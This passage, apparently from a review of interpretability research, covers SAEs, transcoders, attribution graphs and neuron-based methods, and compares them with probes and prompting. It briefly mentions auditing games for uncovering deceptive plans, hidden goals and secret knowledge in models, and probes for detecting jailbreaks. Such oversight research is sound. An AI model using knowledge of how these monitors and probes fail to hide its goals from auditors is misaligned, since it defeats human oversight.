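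Mistakes also looked different from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, below the simple alternative, and one trained on word problems did worse than guessing on logic. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems, but worse on logic (65.2 against 75.9). One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, with some loss in performance, but it apparently has to see examples of each.

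The shape of the graph seemed to matter less than the paper's title suggests. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about connections lowered the AUROC only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those about the latents' strength and influence lowered it to 88.3. Most wrong steps resembled some of the correct ones, but other correct steps resembled few or no wrong ones. The graphs may therefore be more useful for confirming that certain steps are right than for identifying the wrong ones.

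Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct a model's mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained a strongly active latent in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a latent. These two cases show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would work.

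The team trained its own transcoders, so it needed only the code from the release. A company the size of Meta could have written that code itself, so circuit-tracer saved the team time but was not essential to the research.

### Reading many graphs

In the studies above, either a person reads one attribution graph closely or a program reduces thousands of them to statistics. Several projects try to combine the two approaches by having software read the graphs closely.

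Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model the descriptions of the latents or neurons in a graph and had it group those with similar roles. They tested this on 100 two-step prompts like the one about Dallas and Austin. In 97 of the 100, the groups included one for the intermediate step.

This test favoured the method, because the annotating model could presumably also predict the intermediate step. Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, where nobody knew what to expect, and had another model flag the interesting ones for people to review. They describe this as a proof of concept. It could help researchers choose which graphs to examine, but somebody would still have to test each explanation on the model being studied.

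*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups latents by how they respond to prompts about different concepts, so it relies less on existing descriptions of them. On two graphs about capitals, the selected latents had an average completeness score of 0.83 but a replacement score of 0.53, so errors accounted for nearly half of the influence on the answer.

Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs tool uses a method from systems biology to search graphs for recurring patterns. Kenney applied it to 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and found that the most prominent pattern was the feedforward loop, in which A influences B and both influence C.

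Finding feedforward loops in attribution graphs is not very surprising, because edges in these graphs only run forward. Any three nodes that are all connected to each other must therefore form such a loop. To show that the loops are unusually common, researchers would have to compare the graphs with random ones whose edges also run only forward. Differences between tasks are potentially more interesting, because the same restriction applies to every task's graphs.

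Kenney's project borrows a method from another science to study language models. Fewer projects apply the tools to questions in other sciences. The medical triage study described earlier used a natural language autoencoder on Gemma, and another group used transcoders to study models of cell biology. Google DeepMind says such tools might help explain models like C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped identify a possible cancer therapy. It notes that it did not train Gemma Scope 2 on that model.

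### How much people use the tools

The clearest usage figures are for attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's users made about 7,000 in roughly the first ten weeks, but that total is a poor guide to how many people did research with them. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs, about a seventh of that number, in a single automated experiment.

The record of 100,000 API calls a day in June 2025 has the same problem. One program that looks up labels can make thousands of calls, while a researcher who works offline with downloaded files makes none. Even a count of papers that cite Gemma Scope would include papers that only mention it as background or that criticise it.

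The tools have reached beginners through the ARENA course, which taught with the first Gemma Scope. Lin and colleagues describe software built by one ARENA learner, Zach Goldfine, that helps an AI coding agent repeat published interpretability experiments on other models. A first draft used six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to repeat an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. Another contributor, Melissa Wessel, made a page that shows two Neuronpedia latents side by side, for example one from a base model and one from its chat version.

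Neuronpedia selected these cases for its blog. They show that people outside the labs build on the public material, but not how many do, or how many ARENA students continue with interpretability after the course.

### How independent the users are

Many of the best-known results come from people with close links to the labs.

| Study | Links to the labs behind the tools |
|---|---|
| Names a model doesn't recognise | Both lead authors tested Gemma Scope before its release; two of its authors are co-authors |
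| Secret words (first study) | Two Gemma Scope authors are co-authors |
| Secret knowledge (second study) | Three Gemma Scope authors and two Anthropic researchers are co-authors |
| Checking reasoning | Conducted at Meta; the first author later contributed to circuit-tracer |
| Fine-tuning | Chopra reports no affiliation |

Google DeepMind thanks Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso as beta testers in the first Gemma Scope paper, and their own study came out about three months later. That study and both studies of secrets were projects in MATS, a program where junior researchers work with experienced mentors. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote all three studies.

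Some work with attribution graphs also came from people who had helped build the tools. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a 2026 study by Hanna and Ameisen, who both helped create circuit-tracer, on whether models plan rhymes in advance. They apply a good standard, requiring evidence that the model represents the rhyming word before writing it and that this representation affects which word it writes.

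These links don't seem to have made the results more flattering, and people who know a tool well may be better at finding its faults. In the second study of secrets, people who had built Gemma Scope reported that simple text-based methods beat their SAEs, and they corrected a flaw that had favoured the internal methods.

Close links between researchers and a lab make it harder to tell how useful the releases are to outsiders. A mentor from the lab can suggest a good question, recommend a particular SAE and recognise a misleading result. Chopra's work is better evidence that someone without such help can use the files and labels, though a mentor might have noticed that the count of flipped latents was fixed in advance.

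Zhao and colleagues are independent in a different sense, because they worked at a competitor of both Google and Anthropic and their results with circuit-tracer don't depend on either company's models. However, they had far more computing power than most academic groups.

### Progress on the 2024 list

The first Gemma Scope paper ends with 25 open problems that Google DeepMind hoped the release would help with. Two of the three uses that the company later highlighted, those involving hallucinations and secrets, were not on that list, though the company mentioned hallucinations in the paper's introduction as a hoped-for application. Outside researchers found these two uses with help from their mentors.

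The problems on the list have had mixed success:

| Problem in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| What does fine-tuning change? | Chopra and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* offer partial answers |
| What happens during chain-of-thought reasoning? | Zhao and colleagues can detect some errors, using Llama and their own transcoders |
| Why do wide SAEs split general features? | Matryoshka training reduces the related problem of absorption |
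| How can circuit-finding work on larger models? | Circuit-tracer uses transcoders on models with billions of parameters |
| How does Gemma 2 2B add numbers? | Anthropic traced addition in Claude, but the question is still open for Gemma |
| How reliable are claims about latents? | Audits found many wrong or vague labels |
| Are there features that are not directions? | Still open |

Researchers made some of the progress on these problems without Gemma Scope. Zhao and colleagues worked on Llama, for example, and Anthropic developed its circuit method on its own models. The list of problems is therefore better evidence of the field's interests than of what the release achieved.

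Google DeepMind revised the list for Gemma Scope 2, keeping 18 of the problems, some with changes. It dropped seven, including all three on improving SAEs and one on whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts. This fits the team's move away from basic research on SAEs.

The four additions are more practical. One is about real failures, including hallucinations and misleading written reasoning, and another is about whether SAEs can reveal deceptive plans or hidden goals in an auditing game. These additions bring the list closer to what researchers had already been doing with the first release. A third is about finding and removing false correlations that a model relies on. The last is a request for practical tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines.

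## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Because Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope's weights, other researchers could test its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without paying to train their own. They typically compare an SAE with a simpler method on the same task. The simplest way to steer a model is to put the request in the prompt, and the simplest way to detect whether a text involves some concept is to use a linear probe trained on labelled examples. SAEs have performed worse than the simpler methods in most of these comparisons, though some of the tests put SAEs at an unfair disadvantage.

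### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to include a concept in its answers. It tested them on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, and the 500 concepts for each layer came from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAE latents.

Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them as answers that include the concept, and Gemma wrote the other half without it. The examples for one concept cost less than a cent. The simplest trained method, DiffMean, subtracts the average activation on the examples without the concept from the average on the examples with it, much as Lu and colleagues did to find the Assistant Axis. The resulting direction is used both to detect the concept and to steer the model.

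Wu and colleagues tested the SAEs using the latent whose label had supplied the concept, and also using whichever latent best separated the training examples, regardless of its label.

For steering, Gemma answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. The researchers chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the other five. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), which combine as

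score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers. For detection, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
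| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The lowest possible steering score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with an SAE got a zero on at least one criterion. DiffMean did slightly better, beating the SAE on 58.7% of concepts according to the paper's table, or 61.6% according to its text. The probe, another simple baseline, was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAE.

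Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection disappeared when the researchers chose latents by example instead of by label. The SAEs often had a latent that tracked the concept, but it wasn't the one labeled with that concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas, which partly explains the poor results. The detection task may also have been too easy, since counting words alone scored 0.914. Better labels might not have improved steering, because latents chosen by example steered no better than those chosen by label.

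### A reply with different labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal. They also used Gemma Scope, but replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fires, and matched latents to the tags that this share predicted best. After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

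For several of the forums, latents chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA's scores on that model were about 0.6, well above DiffMean's. Prompting was still better. The researchers tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, but they also tested it on a second layer and four other forums, so the result is probably not just a product of the tuning.

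It is less clear that SAEs have caught up with LoRA. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts seem easier, because prompting also improved on them, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement. On the score for including the concept, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed, whereas it stayed wide with Neuronpedia's labels. The remaining gap comes mainly from the harm steering does to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage and don't recommend it for products.

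They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every latent, which would have been unfair to SAEs. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

The two studies also choose latents differently. In AxBench, the researcher starts with a concept and needs a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and keep the pairs that match best. Their result shows that Gemma Scope contains latents that steer well, but a researcher may not find one for a particular concept.

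### Probes on 113 datasets

Detection matters more than steering for monitoring a model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B with Fudan University's SAEs. Co-authors Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had worked on Gemma Scope.

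An ordinary probe takes the whole activation on the last token as input. For an SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those alone. They expected this to help when data was scarce or unreliable, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn patterns that exist only in the training set.

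With many methods and SAEs to try, one of them will win on any given dataset by luck. So for each dataset, the researchers committed to the method that did best on validation data, then scored only that method on separate test data. They did this once with five kinds of ordinary classifier to choose from, and once with SAE probes added.

With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average accuracy. Adding them also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or when one answer was rare. When some training labels were deliberately wrong, validation data could not guide the choice of probe, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

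SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent fired on the English words and never on the French ones, so it represented something narrower than its label.

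### What a fair baseline looks like

Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, on one dataset about the misuse of biology. Its probes used every token of the prompt, not just the last, by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. For a fair comparison, the researchers did the same with each number in the activation for the ordinary probe.

That puts the ordinary probe at a disadvantage, even though it sounds fair. Suppose each token's activation is two numbers, and a concept is present on a token when the first number is much larger than the second. Prompt A has three tokens with activations (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), so the concept is present on the first token. Prompt B has (3, 3), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the concept is absent. The SAE has a latent equal to the first number minus the second, or zero if that is negative.

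| Input to the classifier | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's activation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Latent's highest value | 3 | 0 |
| Highest value of each number | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Attention-pooled score | 2.8 | 0 |

A probe on the last token can't separate the prompts because that token's activations don't contain the necessary information. Taking the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens doesn't help, because it mixes values from different tokens and loses the relation between values within each token. The SAE avoids this problem by computing its latents on each token before the maximum is taken.

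Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probe a better way to use the whole text. An attention-pooled probe learns two directions, q to decide which tokens matter and v to score them:

score = sum over tokens of softmax(x · q) × (x · v)

In the example, with both q and v equal to (1, −1), the first token of prompt A gets 95% of the weight. Prompt A scores 2.8 and prompt B scores zero, so the ordinary probe can now distinguish the two prompts, as the latent does.

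In the real experiment, SAE probes on the last token beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% when attention-pooled probes were added to the ordinary ones. These percentages correspond to one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports 60. With either total, more than half of the apparent gain came from comparing SAE probes that could use the whole text with ordinary probes that could not.

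According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers wanted SAEs to win and repeatedly found promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Google DeepMind's own negative results

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task with direct safety value, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request but only asks for synonyms of its key words.

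An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. Single latents from Gemma Scope did much worse. Probes with about 20 latents could fit the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but did worse on the new ones. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over to new jailbreaks better than a probe that could use the whole activation. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

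Gemma Scope's SAE reconstructions leave out some information that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what this implies about SAEs in general. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as one concept, or as a simple combination of a few, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. The linear probe could then succeed by combining many concepts. Alternatively, the concept may exist and the SAE may have failed to learn it. In either case, someone who wants to detect harmful requests would have no SAE latent for harmful intent to use.

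The team changed course partly because of this experiment and partly because other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The few clear successes involved rather artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it would be easier to find tasks where they do better. It made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

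In December 2025, the month Gemma Scope 2 came out, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Instead, it was working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measuring its progress by experiment.

### Whether better training helps

All these results concern particular SAEs, and later ones could do better. Smith and colleagues considered Matryoshka training promising because it greatly reduced absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases it should cover. Absorption should matter for detection.

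*SAEBench* (2025) gives researchers a common set of tests for such improvements. In addition to reconstruction and the quality of automatic labels, it measures absorption, sparse probing, unlearning and the removal of false correlations, among other things. The SAEBench team trained its own SAEs for the experiments, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive browser for the results.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing test on SAEs from that project, all for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They concluded in a post that reconstruction loss, which most of these designs had improved, may be a poor guide to usefulness. They didn't test Gemma Scope 2 or larger models, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit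 there.

### Scores that random models can match

Automatic interpretability scores, another common measure of SAE quality, have a more basic problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so their latents can't represent anything learned in training. They did not use Gemma Scope or Neuronpedia's labels, but they scored latents with the EleutherAI test that Neuronpedia also offers, in which a judge uses a latent's label to recognise where it fires.

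The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap between the two versions was wider for small models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that a latent can score well just by tracking the input text. Even in a random model, the word "river" starts from the same vector each time, and the layers change that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires on "river", and a language model can label it correctly. The high score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to do anything.

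Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how many different tokens make each latent fire. Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and 3 bits for one that divides its activation equally among eight. It stayed low in random models but rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract things. So SAEs do find learned structure in trained models, but the usual score doesn't measure it. The researchers recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random model.

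### Finding what nobody was looking for

The main defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts without labelled examples, which these tests don't measure. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the concept. AxBench partly illustrates this difference, because the concepts on which DiffMean beat the SAEs came from the labels of the SAEs' own features.

Smith and colleagues accept part of this argument. While preparing their test of harmful requests, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, and say they might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction probably also helped the ordinary probe, which could no longer learn to rely on question marks, so the comparison somewhat understates what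 the SAEs contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used latents to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent for full stops revealed that the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the official labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the official label for 25% of them.

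But in both cases the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same thing. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. The SAE's advantage was partly convenience, because Neuronpedia already had the examples and labels. The SAE also separates several clues, while a probe combines them into one direction.

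The argument that SAEs are useful for discovery is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The latent for unfamiliar names supports it, but in the studies of secret words and instructions, questioning the model often worked better. A fair test would give two groups of auditors the same unfamiliar model, provide one group with SAEs and the other with different tools, and count the real problems each group found.

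### The case for ordinary neurons

A different rival to SAEs appeared in late 2026. SAEs exist largely because researchers thought neurons were too muddled to interpret. If they were wrong, there is less reason to train SAEs. Earlier that year, a team led by Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who had also led AxBench, argued that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B at Goodfire. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

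Part of the increase comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a broader definition of what counts as one job. One neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata considers this one job that has grown, though someone who saw only the final examples might call them unrelated. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise.

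In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published more exact measurements on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The remaining activations are sparse for neurons, but there are still many to interpret. If a layer computes 5,000 neurons for a token, 390 remain, compared with 20 to 150 active latents in a typical Gemma Scope SAE.

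They also tested the written descriptions of neurons. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier came from comparisons with random text, which are much easier than comparisons with similar passages. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict a neuron's value token by token. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. That figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly.

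In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from the Anthropic Fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. Its automatic description, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention that name.

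Using the Jacobian lens as a guide to what each neuron adds, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

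*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained probes. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

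*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that Goodfire's results depend on the texts Goodfire used. Researchers want interpretability mainly for cases where a model does something unexpected, and neurons that are easy to read on ordinary text may not be easy to read in those cases. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes, as a simple baseline, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

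This objection is fair, but it also applies to SAEs. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are worse on multilingual text, and in Anthropic's attribution graphs the transcoder was little help in explaining how the model handled a request in scrambled capitals. Neurons at least have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

### What neurons would mean for large SAE suites

Anyone who downloads a model already has its neurons at every layer, with no further training needed. Those neurons are also the same for everyone, whereas two SAEs trained from different random seeds can have different latents. If neurons prove as useful as SAEs, it would be hard to justify training another Gemma Scope. Neurons don't come with labels, though, so Decode's part of these projects, which is hosting, labelling and search, would be as necessary as before.

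SAEs would still have some uses. Neurons exist only in the MLPs, while Gemma Scope also covers attention outputs and the residual stream. Wide dictionaries also seem better at rare, specific things, such as the two-word phrases in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test. A lab that wants to know whether its next model needs a full suite of SAEs could first train them for a few layers, then compare them with the model's neurons on AxBench and the 113 probing datasets.
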